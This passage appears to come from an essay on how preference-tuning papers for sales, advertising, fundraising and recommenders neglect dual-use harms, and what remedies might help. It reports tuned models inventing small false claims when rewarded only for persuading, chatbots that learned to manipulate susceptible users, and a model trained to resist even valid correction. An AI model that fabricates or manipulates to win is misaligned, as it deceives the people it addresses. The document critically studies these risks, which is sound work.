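The increase for Llama on the sales task is only three or four extra pitches out of 1,024. Three runs of the same check on the untrained model ranged from 1.8% to 2.5%, so this increase could easily be noise. The increase for Qwen on social media, from about 17 posts to 49, is much harder to dismiss as noise, but Llama became more truthful on the same task.

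The false statements were often small. One pitch described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. A post about a bombing gave the death toll as 80, while the news story reported at least 78. The models had explicit instructions to stay truthful, but training rewarded them only for winning.

The audience was simulated, so it's unclear how far these results apply to people. A simulated shopper who sees only the pitch can't know that the case isn't silicone, while a real one might check or return it. El and Zou acknowledge that real users could punish fabrication. When they repeated the experiment with simulated people defined by age, income and education instead of life stories, misleading sales pitches and populist campaign language increased again, but election disinformation did not on average.

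They also tested one result on real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), close to the simulated win rate. This shows that the training made the pitches more appealing to people, but not that people also reward deception. Williams and colleagues' experiments on user feedback, in which chatbots learned to manipulate some users, have the same limitation.

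Even so, these results should worry an applied team. Nobody asked for false statements, but they became more common in five of the six runs in the table, if only slightly in some. OpenAI's block covered elections, but El and Zou met no similar restriction on training for sales or social media engagement.

### Three papers that train models to sell or raise money

Unlike those two studies, which set out to find harm, Jiang and colleagues at Meta were trying to improve a product. For ten weeks, they compared their tuned model, AdLlama, with an older model that only imitated good ads, splitting 34,849 American advertisers about evenly between the two. AdLlama raised the click-through rate from about 3.1% to 3.3%, a relative gain of 6.7%, which means many extra clicks on a platform the size of Facebook.

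The paper's sections on limitations and broader implications don't mention deception, scams or political advertising. The limitations are technical or commercial, such as a possible trade-off between clicks and creativity. The broader implications are all benefits, including help for small businesses that can't afford a marketing expert. The main text is therefore at step 1 of the five-step scale.

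Jiang and colleagues suggest that their method could also rewrite public messages about vaccination or energy use so that they "better resonate with their intended audience". The method could do the same for messages against vaccination, and anyone who thought of the first use would probably come close to thinking of the second. The paper would have reached step 4 with one more sentence on how an advertiser with a false message would benefit from the same tool.

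*AI-Salesman* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) describes a chatbot built for telemarketing. Its training method, GRPO, has the model write several replies and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. This is close to preference tuning, but the score comes from a formula that mostly measures how well the model's reasoning and reply match what an expert salesperson said. Sales professionals playing customers preferred the trained model to the original in 88.5% of comparisons.

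The paper calls misleading claims and inaccurate commitments an unacceptable risk in sales, presents its training as a way to reduce them, and measures factual correctness. It arguably reaches step 5 for that harm. A stricter reader would put it at step 3, because the reward checks facts only by comparing the reply with the expert's.

The results give some support to the stricter reading, because the final model was much better at answering doubtful customers than a version that had only imitated past calls, but no more truthful to them. GPT-4 rated the chatbot's factual correctness out of ten in six parts of a sales call, and the lowest score came in the part where customers raise objections. In that part, the final model scored 4.65 and the imitation-only version scored 4.64. Their scores for meeting the customer's needs were 6.22 and 5.22.

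The main text doesn't discuss customers who feel pressured, or how a fraudster could use an automated telephone sales system. Zhang and colleagues also released 2,000 synthetic sales conversations, which would help anyone build a similar system.

In the fundraising paper, the chatbot also gets a higher reward if donors don't back out after agreeing to give, and this did reduce withdrawals. The paper describes the result as "ethically aligned". Donors who stick to their decision may well have been properly convinced, but backing out is also how people recover from being pushed into something, and a chatbot could reduce withdrawals by making them feel guilty about it. Because the donors were simulated, the results can't show which of these happened. The conclusion promises social good through "responsible persuasion" and names no harm, so on its own it would stay at step 1.

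*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), a different paper on advertising, addresses the subject directly. It presents AI Realtor, a system that writes property listings, which human judges found more persuasive than those by professional estate agents. The paper acknowledges that the technology is dual-use, names misinformation and manipulation, and restricts the system to verifiable facts about each property. It therefore reaches step 5 for misinformation. The restriction does less to prevent manipulation, because a listing can contain only true statements and still omit a defect such as damp in the cellar.

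### Using DPO to resist persuasion

The same kind of training can also make a model harder to persuade. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (Tan, Chin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test called DuET-PD, in which a model answers a multiple-choice question. A simulated user then spends three turns arguing for a wrong answer if the model was right, or for the right answer if it was wrong. A good model should keep its answer in the first case and change it in the second.

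Most of the models gave up correct answers far too often. Llama-3.1-8B gave up 94% to 97% of its correct answers. Simply repeating the wrong answer persuaded open models about as well as citing evidence or experts.

Tan and colleagues then used DPO to train two versions of Llama. For the first, the preferred outputs were replies that refuted misleading arguments, and the rejected outputs were the model's original replies. For the second, which they call Holistic DPO, they added pairs that reward accepting a valid correction.

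| Llama-3.1-8B | Safety: gives in to a wrong argument | Safety: accepts a correction | Knowledge: gives in to a wrong argument | Knowledge: accepts a correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 94.2% | 71.7% | 96.7% | 98.7% |
| Trained only to resist | 0.7% | 1.2% | 6.6% | 14.4% |
| Holistic DPO | 14.0% | 70.3% | 73.5% | 89.4% |

Holistic DPO worked very well on safety questions, but on knowledge questions the model still gave in to persuasion nearly three quarters of the time. The model trained only to resist persuasion rejected almost all of it, even when the other person was right.

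Tan and colleagues reject that version as impractical, but a model that resists correction would suit the kind of censorship that Ball and Hackemann describe, because it would keep to the official account whatever evidence a user gave it. The paper includes the recipe, and the code is public. The ethics statement acknowledges dual use, warning that a better understanding of persuasion could help people exploit it, but says that the paper's defensive focus mitigates this. That focus doesn't limit what other people do with the result, so the statement reaches about step 3.

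### How easily can someone change the message?

Persuasion can do a lot of good. *DiPS* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2026) trained a system to persuade residents to leave their homes during a fire. At each turn, a network picks the strategy most likely to get the person out. In tests with simulated and real people, the system got more of them to leave than an ordinary language model did. The potential for misuse would be a strange reason to object to this. Vaccination is a similar case, and *Large Language Model Chatbot Conversations vs Public Health Materials* (2025) tested chatbots on parents in a randomised trial.

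The methods can have these benefits even if people with bad intentions can use them too, but the risk depends on how much work it takes to change the message. Hackenburg and colleagues' reward model requires almost no work, because its training conversations covered left-wing and right-wing positions on hundreds of issues and the instruction to the chatbot specifies which side to argue. A user who wanted the opposite message could change that instruction without swapping the labels. AdLlama is nearly as flexible, because the advertiser supplies the message. The fire system learned from people deciding whether to evacuate, and much of that may be useless for selling insurance, while AI Realtor needs a list of true facts about a house.

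There is some merit to the argument that a general persuasion tool is fair because every side can use it, particularly since lying didn't make the models more persuasive. But the sides may not have equal access to data or voters, and a dishonest side can keep inventing claims after an honest side runs out of facts. Two equally persuasive chatbots could also leave people with more false beliefs than they started with, if each makes two or three inaccurate claims in every ten.

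Authors could measure how well their system argues for other positions. A team that has tuned a chatbot to encourage vaccination could have it argue for something unrelated, such as a brand of phone, and report how much of its advantage over the untuned model remains. Testing arguments against vaccination would be more informative but would need paid volunteers, their consent and careful debriefing. If most of the advantage disappears, the team can release the model with less concern. If it remains, the team has built a general persuader and has good reason to keep the reward model private.

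## Why are these harms missed, and what makes authors look harder?

Most computer scientists who answer questions on the subject agree that they should think about the harm their work could do, but most also admit that they rarely do so until they have to fill in a form about it. Studies give fairly good evidence that time, rewards and training matter, but very little on whether the word "alignment" reassures authors. None of the studies covered preference tuning specifically.

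### What researchers say about their own habits

In *That's important, but* (2023), Do, Pang and colleagues interviewed 20 computer scientists at ten North American universities. Half were PhD students or postdocs and half were professors, and all did applied research that could lead to systems for the public. All 20 said it was important to consider unintended consequences, but none did so proactively. Ten said they didn't spend enough time on it, and four said they spent none.

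Researchers thought about consequences when a grant application, a university ethics board or a conference required it, or after something had gone wrong. One team put a prototype online without expecting many people to try it. Members of the public sent it more than a million inputs that exposed its faults. The team spent nights debugging and finally published a disclaimer.

Kaffee and colleagues found a similar gap in the spring 2022 online survey that informed their definition of dual use. Of the 48 people who completed it, 77% called dual use somewhat or very important to their research, but only 46% thought about it often or always. When asked about preventing misuse, respondents most often said they did nothing (31.8%). Another 22.7% said they tried to pick tasks that seemed unlikely to lead to harm.

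Those 48 were only 19% of the 256 people who started the survey. Van Miltenburg's 23 respondents came from a mailing list of 400 to 500 researchers on text generation, a response rate of about 5%. People could see what both surveys were about, so those who already cared about the subject were probably more likely to finish. If so, the true share of researchers who often think about misuse is below 46%.

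The answers still show which harms researchers can think of when asked. Van Miltenburg's respondents named misinformation, scams, AI companions that replace human relationships, and technology that persuades people into undesirable behaviour. Several of these harms are missing from the papers on sales, fundraising and advertising, although researchers in a neighbouring field could list them in a short online form.

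People may find it harder to see harm in their own specialty. Kaffee and colleagues asked respondents to rate how vulnerable their tasks were to misuse, from 1 to 5. Text generation and dialogue systems both averaged 3.8. Information retrieval and text mining, the area closest to recommenders, averaged 2.7, the lowest of the 11 areas, and the only harm listed for it was surveillance. Some of these averages may come from as few as three answers, so this is at most a hint.

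### Time, rewards and training

Several of the researchers Do and colleagues interviewed put publishing first. One described a tendency to keep going and get results instead of stopping to think about consequences. A professor said people in machine learning can start a project and finish a paper within three months. Another participant said reviewers give them little reason to slow down, because most don't seriously consider impact statements when they decide on a paper.

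Birhane and colleagues provide evidence on what the field rewards. They recorded which qualities authors presented as desirable in the 100 most cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. Performance appeared in 96% of the papers, generalisation in 89%, efficiency in 84% and novelty in 77%. Only two papers mentioned possible negative effects of the work, and only one of those discussed them. The other 98 included work on identifying people in images and on swapping faces.

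Sixty-eight percent of these papers didn't mention any benefit to society either, so their authors weren't simply hiding the bad news. Most of the papers were written for other researchers, about problems that interest researchers. The applied papers on preference tuning are different. The Meta researchers who tuned advertisements discussed help for small businesses, and one of the teams working on image descriptions discussed hospitals. Once authors write about benefits to the public, they can't easily say that effects on the public are outside their subject.

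The 98% figure would be a poor estimate for current papers. Birhane and colleagues chose the papers for their influence and read only the abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion of each. All the papers also predate the first NeurIPS requirement for an impact statement, so the figure describes what influential authors did when nobody asked them about harm.

Lack of time can't fully explain why these harms are missed, because the one-sentence warning missing from Meta's advertising paper would take only a minute to write. Noticing the problem is harder, and testing for it is harder still. A deadline is likely to leave no time for either.

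Training might help researchers notice harms. None of the 20 interviewees used existing aids, such as decks of cards that prompt designers to think about a product's effects on society. Researchers can also reasonably believe that somebody else has checked for harms. Junior researchers often relied on their advisers to spot problems, while some senior researchers believed that students had learned to do this in ethics courses. Five participants relied on their university's ethics board, although US boards are not supposed to consider long-range effects on society.

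Institutions don't make up for this either. Only 37.5% of respondents to the survey by Kaffee and colleagues felt positive about the support they got for preventing misuse. But most researchers may not need a course, since van Miltenburg's respondents thought of many relevant harms without one. Asking researchers a specific question at the right time might help about as much.

### Distance from users and low risk

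Many of the researchers Do and colleagues interviewed thought their work was too far from the public to need much attention. One said that anyone who wanted to generate fake news at scale probably wouldn't use his team's model. He may well have been right, just as someone who wants to misuse a model can usually manage without the latest variant of DPO. But no one who took this view could say at what stage their research would need a closer look.

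They may also have underestimated how far their work reached. Eighteen of the 20 had already seen their own research have unintended consequences during testing or after release. The interviewers' definition included good and minor consequences, so the 18 had not necessarily caused harm. One participant had worked on a computer vision project that made it easier for the US National Security Agency to spy on people, and said this was "kind of why they were funding us".

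The Kuaishou and Meta teams both tested their systems on real users, so distance from users can't explain why they left out harm. Company authors may have reasons to leave it out that university researchers don't, such as legal review of their drafts or pressure from managers to avoid bad publicity. Do and colleagues interviewed only academics, so their study can't show whether this is true.

Some papers carry too little risk to deserve a discussion. Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *[Extended] Ethics in Computer Security Research*, read all 1,154 papers from the four leading security conferences of 2024 and found no discussion of ethics in 839 (73%). Most of these 839 contained proofs, system designs or methods for detecting vulnerabilities, and many of their authors may have had little to report. The paper on choosing wrong images for preference tuning is probably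 a similar case.

Low risk doesn't explain why papers in more dangerous areas also leave out these harms, though. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (2025) surveys papers on the security of language technology, including methods for attacking it. Most of these papers don't mention misuse, and none discusses dual use, which the survey counts separately. Some authors state that their work has no inherent risks, so they can't be relying on readers to find the danger obvious.

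### Does the word "alignment" reassure authors?

Authors who describe their work as alignment may assume that it already contributes to safety. This is plausible but remains a conjecture. The closest evidence comes from Do and colleagues, who found that researchers tended to treat good intentions as a sign that their work would do little harm. One professor of language processing said, "By design, my research is really geared towards mitigating the problem", and concluded that worrying about negative consequences didn't make sense.

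A team that trains a model to describe pictures more accurately could easily reason the same way. The researchers who trained a model to resist persuasion reasoned this way in their paper, offering their defensive purpose as a mitigation.

Neither example isolates the effect of the word "alignment". People have good intentions in every field, and Birhane and colleagues found that papers published long before the term became a common label for this kind of training almost never discussed harm.

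An experiment could test the idea directly, though nobody seems to have run it. About 200 researchers would read the same short description of a recommender trained on clicks, except that half would read that the method "aligns the model with user preferences" and half that it "raises the click-through rate". Everyone would list the harms they could foresee, and coders who didn't know which version each person had read would count them. With 100 people in each group, the experiment would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations.

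### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

Researchers have proposed many ways to make authors look harder. Very few have tested any of them.

| Remedy | Evidence that it changes what authors do |
|---|---|
| Dual-use checklist | No published trial |
| Minimum length for answers | No published trial |
| Closer scrutiny of applications | Ethics reviews usually lead to added text and occasionally to changed methods |
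| Prompts written for a particular field | Researchers say they would find them useful |
| Mandatory ethics section | Many more authors write something, and some say they thought harder |

Kaffee and colleagues wrote their checklist after their survey and call checklists a starting point for discussion. Authors answer eight questions. They first say whether they have stated the intended use of whatever they create, then whether anyone could use it for surveillance, for military purposes, to harm or oppress a group of people, or to manipulate people intentionally. Finally, they say whether they used any resources to limit misuse, had relevant ethics training, and got approval from an ethics board that reviewed the work for dual use.

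This would have helped some of the teams. The question on surveillance would have raised the subject with everyone working on image descriptions, and the question on manipulation would have done the same for the AdLlama team. The recommendation teams would have benefited much less, because the definition of dual use is narrow. A site that keeps people watching until two in the morning isn't conducting surveillance or intentionally spreading disinformation, so its researchers could truthfully answer "no" and never think about overuse.

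The four questions about harmful uses also cover only whether a use is possible. For any general image-reading model, the answer to nearly all of them is "yes". An author learns more by asking how much easier the new method makes each use. The question about board approval also helps little, because US boards are limited in what they may consider.

Jinnath and Zhao propose a minimum word count for checklist answers because 44.9% of the explanations for "no" answers at EMNLP 2025 were poor, often very short or empty. A minimum would fill the empty boxes, but "We prove an error bound and release no code" is a complete answer in nine words, and a language model can stretch it to 200 without adding anything. Their other proposal, closer scrutiny of the risks of applications, is more promising for applied papers, but it requires time and knowledge that reviewers often lack.

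Researchers like prompts written for a particular field. *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025) is an example from computer security, where one large conference now requires authors to work out whom their research could affect. In *Reflection, Education, Consistency* (2026), Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues asked 20 security researchers to rate several ideas from 1 to 5. Educational material for particular research methods averaged 4.60, while a badge for papers with outstanding ethical reflection averaged 2.45.

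These ratings show what people like, and the researchers had told the raters to ignore whether the ideas were feasible. One junior researcher admitted that he wouldn't read such material before writing his ethics section. A theorist tried to use an existing set of categories, couldn't find one that fitted, and turned to related papers and a language model. Several participants asked for examples from real papers, which are harder to ignore than abstract advice but also easier to copy.

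### Mandatory ethics sections at security conferences

The best evidence on compulsory sections comes from USENIX Security, one of the four leading security conferences. In 2025 it began requiring an ethics section in every paper and gave authors an extra page so that the section wouldn't compete with their results for space. It suggested a starting point for the section but didn't require authors to follow it exactly. Hantke and colleagues report that the conference rejected more than 20% of submissions in the first round, mainly because the section was missing. For 2026, the conference kept the requirement but moved the discussion to a separate appendix (USENIX, 2025).

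Requiring authors to discuss ethics affects whether they do. In 2024, when an ethics section was optional at USENIX Security, 28.3% of its papers used ethics-related terms. A year later, the section was required, and every paper that followed the rules had one. When NeurIPS made its statement optional, fewer authors wrote one.

It is less certain whether authors also think harder. More than half of the researchers interviewed by Hantke and colleagues said that ethics sections helped them reflect on their work. One said of USENIX Security 2025, "I thought more about ethics than I did for any other conference". A former conference chair gave a good reason for requiring the section from everyone, saying that the worst problems tend to appear in papers whose authors don't realise that ethics applies to them. If the section were optional, those authors would leave it out.

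The same interviews contain many complaints. Two junior researchers described copying text from other papers or having a language model write the section. Another former chair said that "almost anyone I've talked to hates it". Six participants pointed out that some work, such as certain cryptographic studies, needs no long discussion. One compared strict enforcement to complicated password rules, which lead people to reuse weak passwords.

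These 20 people probably take ethics more seriously than most of their colleagues, since they agreed to talk about it for about an hour. Only seven had received any ethics training. Nobody seems to have compared the content of the sections before and after the rule changed, which would show whether authors noticed more harms.

Rules may also lead authors to write about the wrong harms. Sri Ramulu and colleagues found that 102 of the 116 papers with human participants (88%) discussed ethics, compared with 213 of the other 1,038 (21%). This is partly because experiments on people raise ethical questions that proofs don't. But reviewers also expect these authors to cover consent, confidentiality and board approval, and the authors know what to write. A team that tunes a recommender could fill a compulsory section with the same topics, explaining how it anonymised the click data and paid its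 annotators, without mentioning what the clicks trained the model to do.

Something similar seems to happen in limitations sections. One of van Miltenburg's respondents suggested using these to explain the risks of the work. *What Limits Us?* (2026), an analysis of the limitations that language researchers report, puts potential for misuse at 1.53% and other societal and ethical risks at 1.42%. Some authors presumably discuss such risks in an ethics statement instead. Still, authors tend to write what usually appears under a heading, and most limitations sections are about technical matters.

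Published text can also understate what authors noticed. Sri Ramulu and colleagues interviewed 24 security researchers, who described weighing harms against benefits and dropping projects they couldn't carry out ethically. Little of this reasoning appears in papers, and abandoned projects don't produce papers. Researchers whose preference-tuning paper stays at step 1 may therefore have discussed overuse at length. That would be to their credit, but an unpublished discussion wouldn't help people who use their code.

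### Rewriting a stock statement

Suppose a team has used preference tuning to improve recommendations on a video site, and its impact statement consists of ICML's stock sentence, which says that no particular consequence needs highlighting. The team could replace it with something like this, in which all the details are invented:

> We trained this model to recommend the videos that viewers are most likely to click. Some viewers click on videos they later regret, so a more accurate model may keep them watching longer than they would like. We gave the new model to a random half of 4,000 of the site's heaviest users, and the next morning we asked all 4,000 whether their time had been well spent. Of those who had used the new model, 31% said no, compared with 24% of the rest. We have not yet fixed this problem. We did not test users under 18, who may find it harder to stop. We are releasing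 our training code, which would also work on any other site's click data. We are not releasing the tuned model or the viewing records.

The new version names the objective, the people it could harm, the test, and the release. It reaches step 4 on the five-step scale because it traces the harm to clicks, the signal the team chose. To reach step 5, the team could treat videos that people regretted as rejected outputs, retrain the model, and report the new percentages.

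It is also short, at about 125 words, well under the average for application papers at NeurIPS in 2020. Unlike the stock sentence, which fits any paper and can't be shown to be false, it contains numbers that would be wrong in another team's paper on translation, or even on a different recommender.

A university team usually has no live site and can't question 4,000 users. It could still run a rougher test on a public dataset of film ratings by counting how often the model's first choice is a film that the user watched and then gave one or two stars. If the tuned model picks more of these films than the old one, that is a warning sign. If the dataset contains only clicks, the team can say that it had no way to measure regret, which is more useful to readers than not mentioning it.

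### Would longer statements only add boilerplate?

Many researchers expect that asking for more text will produce more empty text. Sri Ramulu and colleagues interviewed someone who had helped pioneer ethics sections in security but opposed making them universal, because boilerplate "diminishes the value of ethics sections". The copied sections at USENIX Security and the nearly empty explanations on the EMNLP checklists support this view. Language models have made the problem worse, since an author can now produce a fluent page about privacy and fairness with almost no effort.

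However, the researchers in the study by Do and colleagues thought about consequences mainly when a form required it. If conferences dropped their forms, many authors would probably never consider harm. Some boilerplate may be acceptable if the forms get other authors to think about harm, particularly as those who paste in a paragraph would otherwise have written nothing. Boilerplate becomes a bigger problem if reviewers learn to skip the whole section, because then they also miss the thoughtful ones.

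Both sides can be right about length. The video example became much more informative by answering four questions: what the team rewarded, who could be worse off if the model produced more of it, what the team is releasing, and what it tested. A conference could ask for these answers in every preference-tuning paper and set a maximum length instead of a minimum. Authors with nothing to report could say so and explain why in a sentence or two.

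Requiring citations might also make discussions of harm more substantive. In *A suggestion on how to improve the broader impacts statement requirement*, Jessica proposes moving this discussion into the related work section, where authors would cite critics who have studied the subject. Researchers already know how to find and summarise papers, but many have no training in predicting social effects. A commenter replied that the proposal would create a market for citations, with authors citing any critical paper they could find at the deadline and everybody then copying the same few references, including bad ones.

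That seems a real danger if the citation is compulsory. It is smaller if authors also have to say what their own method changes, because they can't do that by citing someone else's work. Researchers who train a recommender on clicks could cite the experiments in which chatbots learned to manipulate a few susceptible users, but they would still have to explain whether their recommender could learn to identify such people.

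The same commenter suggested a better way to settle the argument, which is to excuse a random half of NeurIPS papers from the requirement and check a year later whether they turned out any less ethical. The commenter expected no difference. But a year is probably too short for most harms to appear, and few could be traced to one paper, so the two halves might look the same even if the statements worked.

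A more sensitive trial would measure what authors notice and change. When authors register a paper, the conference could randomly show them either its usual question about social impact or the four specific ones. Independent readers would compare how many of the foreseeable harms each group had mentioned, tested for or fixed. By letting authors register planned work, the conference could also give some of them the questions several months earlier, while they could still change the model.
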